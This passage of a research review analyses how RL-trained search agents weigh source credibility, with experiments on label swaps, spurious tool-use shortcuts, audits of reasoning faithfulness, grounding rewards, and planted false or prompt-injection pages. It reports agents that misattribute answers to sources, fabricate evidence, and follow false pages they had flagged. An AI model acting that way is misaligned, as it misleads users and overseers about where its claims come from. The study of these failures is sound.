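Their remedy, trust-swap augmentation, shows the model each labeled training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. Both versions have the same correct verdict. The reward is unchanged, and each version forms its own GRPO group, so GRPO compares each answer only with others that had the same labels.

For example, if a university and an official agency both support a claim, the model also sees the claim with both sources marked as low-trust, and it still earns the reward only for "supports". In the doubled training set, low-trust labels appear with all three verdicts. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence or searching, so both can still change in response to the labels.

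At 4B, this lowered the share of changed verdicts in four of six settings:

| Setting (Qwen3 4B) | Ordinary GRPO (%) | Effect of training on both versions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, neutral prompt | 8.9 | −1.1 |
| AVeriTeC, prompt with the rule | 20.0 | −1.5 |
| SciFact, neutral prompt | 3.8 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| SciFact, prompt with the rule | 10.1 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| CONFACT, neutral prompt | 4.4 | −1.5 |
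| CONFACT, prompt with the rule | 8.2 | −1.7 |

Accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly, and the model's confidence and search requests did not become noticeably less responsive. The gain also held when every label became "unknown", a change the model had not seen in training. Rewards that directly encouraged suitable confidence or consistent verdicts did not reduce changes in the main setting.

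The improvement is small in absolute terms. In the main setting, the average number of changed verdicts fell from 72 to 66 per run. All of the reduction came from abstentions, and the reversal rate stayed at 1.9%. Of 29 claims whose verdicts changed in at least four of five ordinary runs, 23 still changed in all three runs with the new training.

At 8B, the method had no detectable effect in any setting. In the main setting, the share of changed verdicts was 14.7%, compared with 15.0% for ordinary GRPO and 10.5% before training. Su and colleagues point out that the 8B runs used a learning rate four times lower, which may have weakened the signal from the swapped versions. But ordinary GRPO raised the share at the same learning rate. If the link between low labels and "refutes" had caused most of that increase, breaking the link should have prevented at least some of it. The result is therefore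 further evidence for a more general cause, such as the greater tendency to abstain.

### Should a source's reliability change a verdict?

Su and colleagues count every changed verdict as an error for two reasons. The labels come from the retrieval system and may be wrong, outdated or under an attacker's control, and a model can already express its doubts through its confidence and search request. They accept that other rules are defensible, so they report reversals separately.

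Ordinarily, though, the reliability of a source is evidence about whether its statement is true. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, set this out using Bayes' theorem. In odds form,

$$\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\neg h \mid e)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} \times \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \neg h)},$$

where $h$ is the claim and $e$ is a source's report. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, depends on the source as well as on what it reports. If a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability $q$, its "yes" multiplies the odds by $q/(1-q)$ and its "no" divides them by the same amount. This assumes that it errs equally often in both directions.

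Suppose high-trust sources are right 90% of the time, medium-trust sources 75% and low-trust sources 60%, and their errors are independent. The table gives the probability that a claim is true before and after a label swap. The prior probability, before considering any sources, is 50% in every row except the last.

| Evidence | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| A high-trust source supports the claim | 90% | 60% |
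| A high-trust source supports it and a low-trust source refutes it | 86% | 14% |
| A high-trust source supports it and a medium-trust source refutes it | 75% | 33% |
| A high-trust source supports a claim that seemed 20% likely beforehand | 69% | 27% |

In the first row, a model that requires 75% certainty should switch to "not enough information". In the other three rows, the more likely answer changes. By this reasoning, a model should sometimes abstain and sometimes reverse its answer when the labels are swapped.

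The calculation is also relevant to Su and colleagues' strongest argument about reversals. For the trained 4B model, 74% of reversals occurred in packs they call high-trust, where the swap lowers every high label together. They argue that no weighting by reliability could explain a switch from "supports" to "refutes" in these cases. Lower trust does not normally turn a report into evidence for the opposite unless the source is wrong more often than right. But their definition of a high-trust pack requires only one high label and no low ones, so a pack can also include medium-trust or unlabeled sources. If one of those disagrees with the high-trust source, the swap makes it the more trusted of the two, as in the third row. Some of the reversals may therefore be reasonable, but the paper doesn't report how often the sources in these packs disagreed, so the number can't be determined.

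Holding the verdict fixed can also conflict with letting confidence fall. If confidence is the probability that the verdict is right, a large enough drop makes another verdict more likely than the original. A model with three options can't coherently keep answering "supports" at 30% confidence, because one of the other two must then be at least 35% likely.

Two of the paper's examples, which TRUSTSWAP counts as errors, show how hard the rule is to apply. The first claim was that US immigration authorities had removed thousands of gang members, and the only evidence was two figures from the agency's own website. When both labels changed from high to low, the trained 4B model switched from "supports" to "not enough information" and asked for another search. A cautious human fact-checker might do the same. The second claim was that mourners did not practice social distancing at the funeral of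 the civil rights leader John Lewis. A Facebook post contradicted it, citing the church's pastor. When the post's label changed from low to high, the model switched from "supports" to "refutes", the correct verdict.

The rule makes more sense when the question is whether the evidence supports the claim, as it is in the prompt. Whether a text supports a claim does not depend on who wrote it or whether it is true. Loi (2026) similarly argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that ignoring the source is right for a proof or anything else a reader can check directly, but discards evidence when the reader has to take someone's word. Loi recommends assessing the strength of an argument separately from the credibility of its source, and then stating how one affects the other. In TRUSTSWAP, however, the correct verdicts for AVeriTeC and CONFACT come from fact-checkers who investigated whether the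 claims were true. When the evidence conflicts, the texts alone may not be enough to reach the same verdict.

Source information can help models reach those verdicts. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the CONFACT dataset and tested the effect of placing expert descriptions of each news source next to its text. The descriptions raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.8 points for all three models on both versions of the dataset. The absolute scores are less impressive, since about 80% of the claims are false and a model could score as well by rejecting every claim. But F1, averaged equally over true and false claims, also rose in all six comparisons. Using a credibility score to help choose which passages the models saw lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 3.8 points, partly because the most credible sources didn't always have the most relevant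 evidence.

In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), two sources make conflicting reports about a fictional event. One source was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, which is no better than chance. The researchers swapped these track records, kept the current reports fixed and measured how often the model's choice followed the better record. By Bayesian reasoning, a reader with no other information should always switch to the source that now has the better record.

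| Model | Identified the better source (%) | Effect of the exchange on its choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |

All six models could tell which source had the better record, but they differed greatly in whether they acted on it. Under Su and colleagues' rule, Qwen3.8-27B would be the ideal model and GPT-6 Sol the worst. When a trusted record settled the question, all six were about 97–100% accurate, so they would have scored nearly the same on an ordinary accuracy test.

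The use of track records also depended on the prompt. For the older Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the exchange from 1 point to 26, and a table of the facts with a rule for weighing them raised it to 64. Zhang, Jiang and Lu did not train any models, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning would make models weigh track records more or less often.

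In both tests, the label or the track record already indicates how reliable a source is, so the model doesn't have to judge this itself. TRUSTSWAP leaves the web domains visible, however, so a model that can assess sources could discount a high label on a Facebook post or a low label on a government website. Some of the verdicts may have changed because the model failed to do this. But the test is only indirect evidence about search agents, which usually receive no labels and have to judge a page from its address, author and content.

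### Irrelevant tags and needless searches

A one-cue test is easier to interpret when the cue is clearly irrelevant to the right response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, added meaningless tags to training questions and tested whether the tags later led an agent to search. Their test covers how the agent decides to look for evidence, not how it judges what it finds.

Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 math problems, for which a Python interpreter helps. In each run, every question of one kind carried the same tag. A factual question might start with "[REFERENCE]" or with a line resembling a web index entry. In another run, the tag was an instruction about how to format the answer. The researchers then gave the trained model math problems with and without the tag.

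| Tag on factual questions in training | Searches on DeepMath, without → with tag (%) | Searches on GSM8K, without → with tag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web index line | 2.7 → 22.6 | 0.9 → 40.1 |
| Formatting instruction | 1.7 → 23.4 | 0.0 → 9.5 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 1.8 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 21.3 |

The largest increase in how often an agent searched was 39 points. An agent trained on the same questions without tags searched at most 2 points more often when a tag appeared. The problem wasn't always visible in the final answers. With the web index line, the agent searched on far more GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the line. With the formatting instruction, accuracy was almost 12 points lower.

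This could happen because searching tended to help on every tagged question in the training data, so the updates made searching more likely when the tag was present. The agent never saw a tagged question that didn't need a search. Even if it had, an unnecessary search would not have lowered its reward as long as the answer was right.

The effect appeared only for searching, which the agent had learned to do well. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on math stayed between 45% and 50%. When the researchers instead put programming tags on the math problems, those tags did not clearly increase Python use on factual questions.

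The tag's meaning also mattered. Programming tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model must learn to use a tool well before it can form such a shortcut, and that a tag with a related meaning strengthens the shortcut. The first conclusion rests on a comparison of two tools, which differ in more than how well the agent learned to use them.

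The shortcut also depended on how consistently the tag predicted the need to search. With the formatting instruction, the increase on DeepMath was 22 points at 100% correlation and 12 points at 80%, but it disappeared at 70%. Training data may therefore not need to be perfectly balanced to prevent a shortcut, although the threshold could differ for other cues or longer training.

To remove the effect, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary. The agent lost 0.5 points for every unnecessary call:

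$$r = r_{\text{answer}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls}).$$

A right answer with two needless searches then earned 0, the same as a wrong answer with none. The effect of the tags fell to 0.2 points or less in five of the six comparisons and to 0.3 in the other, and accuracy on math problems was no lower than with training without tags. The published results with this reward cover only math, where the agent had almost no reason to search, so they don't show whether it still searched when a factual question required it. The judge's instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it, and they count searches that only double-check an answer as unnecessary. Such a reward could discourage an agent that needs to compare sources from making the searches that would expose a false page.

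All these results come from one model, with 30 training steps and a single random seed per run. Differences of a few points could easily be chance, since some control runs varied by as much as 5 points. The increases of 20 points or more are much larger than that, but repeated runs on other models would be needed to establish how common the shortcut is.

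## Audits of the written reasoning

A one-cue test can show that a feature of the input changed a model's answer, but not how the feature led to that answer. Search agents write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers have also tried reading it. In the most common kind of audit, a second language model checks whether the reasoning agrees with the search results.

An audit of the written reasoning can catch a correct answer credited to the wrong source, as in an example from Huang and colleagues, who developed the SOAR training method. The question was where France and the United States signed the Louisiana Purchase in 1803. Search-R1 found three documents about the treaty, none of which named the place. Its written reasoning cited the search results as the source for Paris, and it answered "Paris". The answer is right, but it can't have come from the search results, so it presumably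 came from the model's memory.

The auditor can tell that the agent answered from memory only because Paris is missing from the documents. If one document had mentioned Paris, the agent might still have answered from memory, and its explanation would have looked accurate. Each token of the answer depends on the model's weights and all the text before it, so the answer can come directly from a passage or from memory even when the written reasoning describes a different source.

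*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on whether written steps lead to an answer or only justify it afterwards. Some researchers test this by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The two main audits of Search-R1 only examine the reasoning as written, so they measure whether texts agree with one another, not what caused the answer.

### Three checks on search agents

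Xu and colleagues call their method VERITAS. It checks three transitions in an agent's output:

- **From reasoning to query.** The query should look for something that the reasoning identified as missing.
- **From search results to reasoning.** The reasoning after a search should use the results, without ignoring them, contradicting them or adding unsupported claims.
- **From reasoning to answer.** The final answer should appear in the reasoning just before it.

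In the journal version of May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the first two judgments, and a text match makes the third. The table shows HotpotQA results for four 7-billion-parameter agents, all trained with outcome-based rewards. ReSearch and DeSA are similar to Search-R1.

| Agent | Right answers (%) | Query follows from reasoning (%) | Reasoning uses results (%) | Answer appears in reasoning (%) |
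|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (PPO) | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

The agents' accuracy differs by only 3 points, but their scores for using the results range from 16% to 59%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the written reasoning.

Conversely, an agent can use the passages and still get a low score, because the judge can't credit it for using passages that it never discusses. After a search, the version of Search-R1 in the second row often wrote only what it still needed to find out. In one case it wrote that it needed to find the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and then immediately answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". Yet a comparable model trained without documents gets only 24.2% of HotpotQA questions right, so this agent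 must have taken many of its answers from the passages.

The scores also depend on the version of the audit. In the paper's first version, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. Search-R1 scored 67% for using search results on HotpotQA when trained with PPO and 58% with GRPO. The PPO score is 11 points lower in the journal version, a larger difference than the 9-point gap between the two algorithms. The change of judge may not be the only reason, since the two Claude models usually agreed on individual cases. One author labeled 100 examples by hand and agreed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 85 of them.

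### Rewarding reasoning that uses the results

Xu and colleagues then added two of the checks to Search-R1's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{exact match}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{results}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{answer}}.$$

$R_{\text{results}}$ rewards reasoning that uses the search results, and $R_{\text{answer}}$ rewards an answer that appears in the reasoning. Scoring every response with Claude during training would have been too slow and expensive, so the team trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate Claude's judgments. They added the new rewards only after the first pass through the training data. The table shows averages over seven datasets.

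| Training | Right answers (%) | Reasoning uses results (%) | Answer appears in reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| With results reward | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| With answer reward | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| With both | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

The results reward raised the score for using results by 9 points and accuracy by 1.6. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding faithful reasoning doesn't trade off against accuracy, but their ablations suggest that it eventually does. When they applied the results reward from the start of training, the score for using results rose further, to 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. Raising the weights above 0.05 also made the agent less accurate. The researchers attribute both effects to the agent focusing too much on the faithfulness reward.

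The gain in faithfulness is also less certain than it looks, because the same model supplied the reward during training and scored the agents afterwards. The agent may have learned to write in a way that this model scores highly, for example by restating a passage before giving an answer it would have given anyway. The team used a different judge for the agents in the first table, but not to measure the improvement from training. The size of the improvement also differs between versions of the paper. For multi-step questions, the first version reported a rise from 47% to 84%, whereas the journal version's figures imply a rise from about 51% to 58%.

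Even a real improvement would not mean that the agent judges credibility. An agent passes the second and third checks if it finds only the unsigned blog, writes that the blog gives a figure of 97 billion neurons, and answers "97 billion" without assessing whether the blog is reliable.

### Separating memory from search results

SOAR, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to make the source of an answer visible. It changes each search as follows:

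1. The agent writes a query, and the search engine returns three passages.
2. The same model receives the query on its own, without the passages or the earlier reasoning, and lists relevant facts from memory.
3. The software shows the agent both sets of information, labeled "external" and "internal".
4. Before its final answer, the agent declares which of the two it is using.

Apart from a final normalization, the reward is

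$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{match}}.$$

$R_{\text{match}}$ is 1 if the answer matches the information from the declared source. A program checks this by matching text. Replacing the program with Claude Opus 4.8 raised average accuracy only from 41.6% to 41.9%.

Now suppose that the agent's memory gives 86 billion neurons and that the search finds both the university's page and the blog. With correct formatting, the rewards are:

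| Answer | Declared source | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 86 billion | Internal | 1.3 |
| 86 billion | External | 1.3 |
| 97 billion | External | 0.3 |
| 97 billion | Internal | 0.2 |

The first two responses earn the same reward, although one credits memory and the other the documents. The program can check that the declared source contains the answer, but not that the agent got the answer from there. Part of the credit assignment problem that SOAR was meant to solve therefore remains. The declaration is more informative when only one source contains the right answer, because the agent can then learn which source tends to be right for which questions.

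To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol decide whether each response relied on facts in the information shown to the agent. If it did not, they counted it as evidence fabrication. The judge's instructions told it to disregard whether the answer was right. These are the results for agents with 3 billion parameters:

| Agent | All answers (%) | Right answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
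|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08 | 7.57 | 24.14 |
| Separate sources, no match reward | 6.75 | 2.75 | 10.79 |
| SOAR | 4.05 | 1.34 | 6.92 |

Huang and colleagues describe the match reward as the main driver of this improvement, but separating the sources accounts for 9.3 of the 12 points. Some of that gain may come from a change in what counts as fabrication. When Search-R1 states from memory that the treaty was signed in Paris, the fact is missing from the information block, so the response counts as fabricated. When SOAR does the same, the fact appears in the block under "internal", so the judge may count it as grounded. The label still helps readers see that the claim came from memory, but it doesn't mean that the agent relied less on memory or that the claim is true.

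Comparing the last two rows avoids this problem, because both agents see their recalled facts in the block. The comparison suggests that the match reward itself lowered fabrication by 2.7 points. Human reviewers agreed with 197 of 200 sampled decisions by the judge, so it seems to have applied its definition consistently.

VERITAS finds a problem in about 40% of Search-R1's reasoning, while SOAR finds one in 16%, largely because they count different things as problems. VERITAS flags reasoning that ignores a search result, even if the reasoning makes no unsupported claim. The audits also used Search-R1 models of different sizes.

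Another SOAR experiment is more directly relevant to training with false passages. In 5% of the training examples, all with questions the model could answer from memory, Huang and colleagues replaced the correct evidence with misleading text. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose from 16.08% to 18.23%, and its accuracy at 7 billion parameters fell from 41.5% to 37.6%. SOAR's fabrication rate rose only from 4.05% to 4.38%, and its accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.9%.

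This is what theory predicts for falsehoods about familiar facts. The increase in fabrication was small, but so was the share of altered examples. The tests used ordinary search results, so they don't show whether either agent became better at rejecting false passages.

### When grounding and credibility conflict

Both audits treat agreement with the supplied information as good. Some researchers have gone further and made it the main goal of training. In March 2026, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models for cardiac diagnosis and legal questions with the reward

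$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + (1 + g),$$

where $g$ is the probability that a passage supports the model's reasoning minus the probability that it contradicts it. A separate model estimates both probabilities for each passage, and $g$ comes from the passage with the strongest verdict in either direction. The grounding term is worth up to 2 points, and correctness at most 1.

Consider what happens if the search for the number of neurons returns only the blog. The table uses invented probabilities.

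| Response | Supports | Contradicts | Correctness | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "97 billion", based on the blog | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.94 |
| "86 billion", rejecting the blog | 0.02 | 0.93 | 1 | 2.09 |
| "The only source is an unsigned blog, so I can't give a reliable figure" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.50 |

A good judge of credibility would choose one of the last two responses, but the false answer receives the highest reward. Tamo and colleagues apply the same priority in their categories. They call a wrong answer that follows the evidence a "grounded error", and a right answer that contradicts the evidence a "lucky guess", even if the model had good reason to believe that answer.

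The conflict is much weaker if the search also returns the university's page, because "86 billion" then has a supporting passage too and can earn about 3.94. When the evidence includes a true passage, correctness can determine which answer earns more, so the reward fails mainly when all the relevant evidence is false.

Such a reward makes sense in the settings Tamo and colleagues chose. A doctor wants a diagnosis based on the patient's records, not on what is common in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that the reward doesn't check whether the evidence is correct. Their ablation shows that it also has a drawback when the evidence is good. Diagnosis scores are F1, and grounding is the average of $g$ over all passages, times 100.

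| Model | Diagnosis, without → with grounding reward | Grounding, without → with grounding reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.5 → 54.5 | 56.4 → 77.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.7 → 46.8 | 39.4 → 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.2 → 49.3 | 25.8 → 38.0 |

All three models still did better than before training, but reinforcement learning without the grounding reward made their diagnoses more accurate.

Other grounding rewards give no points for a false answer. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave a statement 0.5 points if it contained a reference answer. Only such statements could gain another 0.5 for a correct citation or lose 0.5 for an incorrect one. "97 billion" would earn nothing, however well the blog supported it. But the researchers did not test the reward with planted false passages.

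The training method improved grounding for most models but sometimes made their answers less correct. It lowered Qwen3 4B's correctness score on ASQA from 62.5 to 51.3 when the model answered without reasoning first. Models that reasoned first benefited more from the training, especially in recognizing when the documents lacked the information needed to answer a question.

### Abstaining or reporting the conflict

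A model can decline to answer instead of repeating the blog or contradicting it. Declining is consistent with both grounding and caution about the source. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose explicitly whether to answer. They removed the supporting passage from half of the training examples, and the model had to either quote its evidence or declare the evidence insufficient. It received 0.5 points for correct formatting and 1 point for the right choice. If the evidence was sufficient, it could earn more for quoting the right sentences and answering correctly.

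After training, Qwen3 4B recognized insufficient evidence for 74.9% of unanswerable questions about scientific papers, up from 42.2%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. On HotpotQA, its recognition of insufficient evidence rose from 60.8% to 66.2%, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 89.5% to 91.6%. In the same test, an agent whose reward had not covered missing evidence recognized it in fewer than 1% of cases.

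If the only passage were the blog, the evidence would be labeled insufficient under GRACE's rules because the true passage is missing. A model would receive 1.5 points for giving that label and 0.5 for quoting the blog. The reward could therefore teach some judgment of credibility if the training set contained such cases. But in the training data, the remaining passages were distractors, so the model only had to detect that they did not answer the question.

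Abstaining also withholds information a reader might want. A more useful response would be: "The only page I found gives 97 billion, but it is unsigned and conflicts with the usual figure of about 86 billion." The first part is grounded in the passage, and the rest gives reasons to doubt the figure. None of these rewards favors such a response. Exact match gives it no credit, and a grounding reward may count the second figure as a contradiction. A suitable reward would have to score claims about what a source contains separately from claims about the world.

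*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) examines the same dilemma in medicine, using altered study results. In one setup, the model first answers from memory and then sees that answer next to the altered evidence, which makes the conflict explicit. It can also answer "uncertain".

### Recognizing a falsehood without resisting it

Reporting a conflict protects users only if the model's doubts affect what it recommends or does. In *Cordon-MAS* (May 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-Chat without training it. They planted a false document for each of 100 questions and gave the model the search results. It endorsed the false claim for 34% of the questions. In a second version, they instructed it to check for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and answer "I don't know" if in doubt. It still endorsed the false claim for 24%, even though, according to Yu and colleagues, its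 reasoning had noted the contradictions.

The 24% may include responses that repeated a claim without endorsing it. Yu and colleagues also report that the model answered "I don't know" to 82% of the questions with planted documents. If both figures cover the same 100 questions, at least six responses were counted as both an endorsement and an "I don't know."

The model did better when its judgment of the documents determined how it answered. Endorsements fell to 10% in a third version, in which the model first classified the documents as dangerous or safe, then answered from memory if they were dangerous and from the documents if they were safe.

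Yu and colleagues suggest that no prompt can solve the problem completely, because a model has to process a false passage to judge it, and the passage then influences everything the model writes afterwards. But a passage can influence a model without being believed, as when the model rejects the blog because it is unsigned. The argument explains why a prompt can't guarantee that a model will resist false passages, but it gives no reason to expect that a model would fail to learn to resist them.

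Qwen3.8-27B showed a similar gap in the track-record test by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, where it recognized the better source without acting on it.

Training can apparently narrow the gap. In *Beyond Belief* (October 2026), Kanaan, Lee and colleagues tested five models that could act on what they read, using 196 false notices, each paired with a legitimate one, and 204 attacks adapted from archives. A simple warning made four of the five models significantly less likely to carry out harmful instructions, though it could also stop them from completing legitimate tasks.

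Supervised fine-tuning on false notices also reduced harmful actions on the archived attacks, which were not in the training data. The protection was weaker when the researchers did not ask the models to rate a notice's credibility before acting. Writing down a judgment therefore seems to have affected what the models did next, an effect that reading their explanations alone could not have shown.

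## Search agents tested on misleading web pages

Most of the training experiments used Wikipedia passages or altered versions of them. On the live web, a false page can look as credible as a true one and describe events too recent to be in the model's training data. Two research groups have added false pages to genuine search results to test how agents respond.

### One false page among genuine results

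Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, first posted in September 2025, built 300 test cases, with 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, biased claims, advertising, harmful advice and prompt injection. A language model, o4-mini, prepared each case in three steps:

1. It described a realistic situation in which an ordinary question could lead to the risk.
2. It chose a harmful outcome and a type of website that could cause it. The events had to postdate the tested models' training data.
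3. It wrote guidelines for the false page and a checklist for recognizing the harmful outcome in an answer.

The researchers then tried each case on a simple agent using Qwen3-8B. They kept a case only if the agent produced the harmful outcome with the false page and avoided it without that page. They kept 60 of the 318 misinformation cases.

In the main test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the false page, and the software added it to the end of live Google search results. If an agent searched several times, the page appeared only in the first set of results. GPT-4.1-mini also scored the answers against the checklists, and its scores matched those of two human reviewers on 96% and 98% of a sample of 200.

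One question is what evidence links a new migraine drug called Neurozap to severe liver damage. The drug appears to be invented, so an agent can't identify the false page from what it already knows. If the genuine results don't mention the drug, the best answer is that the evidence is too weak to support the claim.

The table shows the percentage of answers with the harmful outcome, averaged over three runs. In the first design, the software searches once with the user's exact question. In the second, the model decides whether to search and can do so up to three times. The third splits the question into parts and searches in several rounds.

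| Model | One fixed search | Up to three searches | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 70.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1 | 65.8 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 30.6 |
| o4-mini | 60.2 | 43.8 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8 | 4.6 | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9 | 4.9 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 | 18.4 | 5.0 | not tested |

Without the false page, the average failure rate was 0.81%, so the page caused nearly all of these failures. But the percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only cases that had already fooled one model, Qwen3-8B. This selection also inflates Qwen3-8B's own failure rate.

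Misinformation was the most effective of the five risks. With one fixed search, it succeeded 72.9% of the time on average and 35.6% of the time against GPT-5. GPT-5's low rates in the table don't mean that it resists false pages in general. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested models on an artificial internet of thousands of articles, where a single plausible false article at the top of the search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%.

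### Reasoning, searching and warnings

Dong and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be safer. But with one fixed search, reasoning models ranged from 18.4% for GPT-5 to 85.5% for Qwen3-8B, so the category predicts little about an individual model. Asking GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason for longer did not clearly help. Dong and colleagues did not test Search-R1 or any similar agent, so their results can't show whether training a model to search makes it more or less easily misled.

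GPT-4.1-mini failed less often when it was forced to search more. When it could choose when to stop, its failure rate stayed near 74% whether it was allowed three, six or nine searches, because it often stopped early. When it had to use all of them, the rate fell to 50%, 44% and 37%, respectively. With the same number of forced searches, the deep research design failed more often, so its advantage in the table probably comes from searching more.

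That improvement could occur without better judgment, because every search after the first added only genuine results, which could outnumber the false page or push it out of consideration. When the researchers planted the page in the last of three searches, it misled the agents more often.

Dong and colleagues also tested two defenses on agents with one fixed search. A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites had little effect. A separate filter, which used GPT-4.1-mini to check the results first, roughly halved the failure rate, although it caught only 44.2% of the false pages. The model can identify some pages as unreliable but still follows them when answering a question, which they call a "knowledge-action gap". If the filter's detection rate and the model's 90.5% failure rate apply to the same cases, the model followed a page it could have detected in at least about 35% of them.

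The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini examine summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning from 842 runs. They report that 151 of the 178 answers written without reflecting on the search results were unsafe. This can't be right, because their two other tallies of the same runs contain only 150 unsafe answers in total. Swapping two numbers in the first tally makes all three agree:

| Feature of the reasoning summary | Unsafe answers if present | Unsafe answers if absent |
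|---|---|---|
| Reflects on the search results (corrected) | 123 of 664 (19%) | 27 of 178 (15%) |
| Discusses the credibility of sources | 106 of 715 (15%) | 44 of 127 (35%) |
| Cautions against the false page | 123 of 645 (19%) | 27 of 197 (14%) |

Answers were safer when the reasoning discussed credibility, though the cases may also have differed in difficulty. General reflection on the search results showed no such benefit. For 123 of the 150 unsafe answers, the summary had included a warning about the false page, so the model often detected the problem but still answered unsafely.

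### False conclusions in research reports

An agent that writes a long report has more chances both to catch an error and to reuse it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested such agents on 100 research tasks. For each task, DeepSeek-V4 Pro devised a false conclusion and wrote documents to support it. In a task about simulating an electric field around a catalyst, the planted documents claimed that a chemistry program had a new command for this, that the command improved accuracy by at least 17.3%, and that 92% of research groups in the field already used it.

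The researchers confirmed by hand that every conclusion was false. They kept a document only if five models with search access all classified it as misleading, which left 5,933 documents.

The experiments covered two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each run with three models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it only mentioned it. The table shows averages over the six agent-model combinations. Except where noted in the table, agents could encounter up to three documents that looked like academic papers from prestigious institutions.

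| Condition | Reports adopting the false conclusion (%) |
|---|---|
| No false documents | 0 |
| One false document | 54.7 |
| Three false documents | 61.0 |
| Low-authority publishers | 46.2 |
| Written as social media posts | 37.5 |
| Added to the first search results | 40.5 |
| Added just before the report was written | 85.5 |

The agents' adoption rate fell by 15 points from the highest level of source authority to the lowest, even though the document generator had instructions to write equally well for every level and change only the apparent publisher. In Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, it fell further, from 54% to 8%. Giving more weight to prestigious institutions is usually sensible, but these were invented, so an agent would have needed to check whether the institution and its claims existed.

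The agents' own models could apparently do that check, since all three were among the five that had classified every planted document as misleading when asked directly to verify it. A research agent, however, has to decide for itself that a claim needs checking.

Zhu and colleagues tried to prompt this checking in DeerFlow, which adopted 60–76% of the false conclusions without a defense:

- **Before the research.** A prompt told the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified, and to base its conclusions only on primary sources or independent, reliable ones. Adoption fell to 37–57%.
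- **After the research.** A second agent, using the same model, searched for evidence on each important claim in the report. It kept the supported claims, corrected the contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the rest. Adoption fell to 20–58%.
- **Both.** Adoption ranged from 15% to 62%. With Intern-S1-Pro, the combination did worse than either defense alone.

The second agent searched the same collection, including the planted documents, so it could find a false claim again and treat that as confirmation. The prompt worked better than the warning in *SAFESEARCH*, perhaps because DeerFlow, unlike the agents in that test, could run further searches. Lower adoption could also mean that the agents had become warier of all surprising claims, including true ones.

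### Developers' reports of spontaneous cross-checking

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) report more careful behavior from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained with GRPO while it searched the live web. They say it learned to compare sources without being taught to. The reward was the F1 score of the final answer, with a penalty for bad formatting.

The paper's evidence for this behavior consists of four example runs of planning, cross-checking, changing a search that went wrong, and declining to answer. In the cross-checking example, the agent found the right answer with its first tool call and then verified it with further steps. The paper doesn't report how often this happened before or after training. The average number of tool calls rose during training, but an agent can also make more calls because it splits questions into smaller steps.

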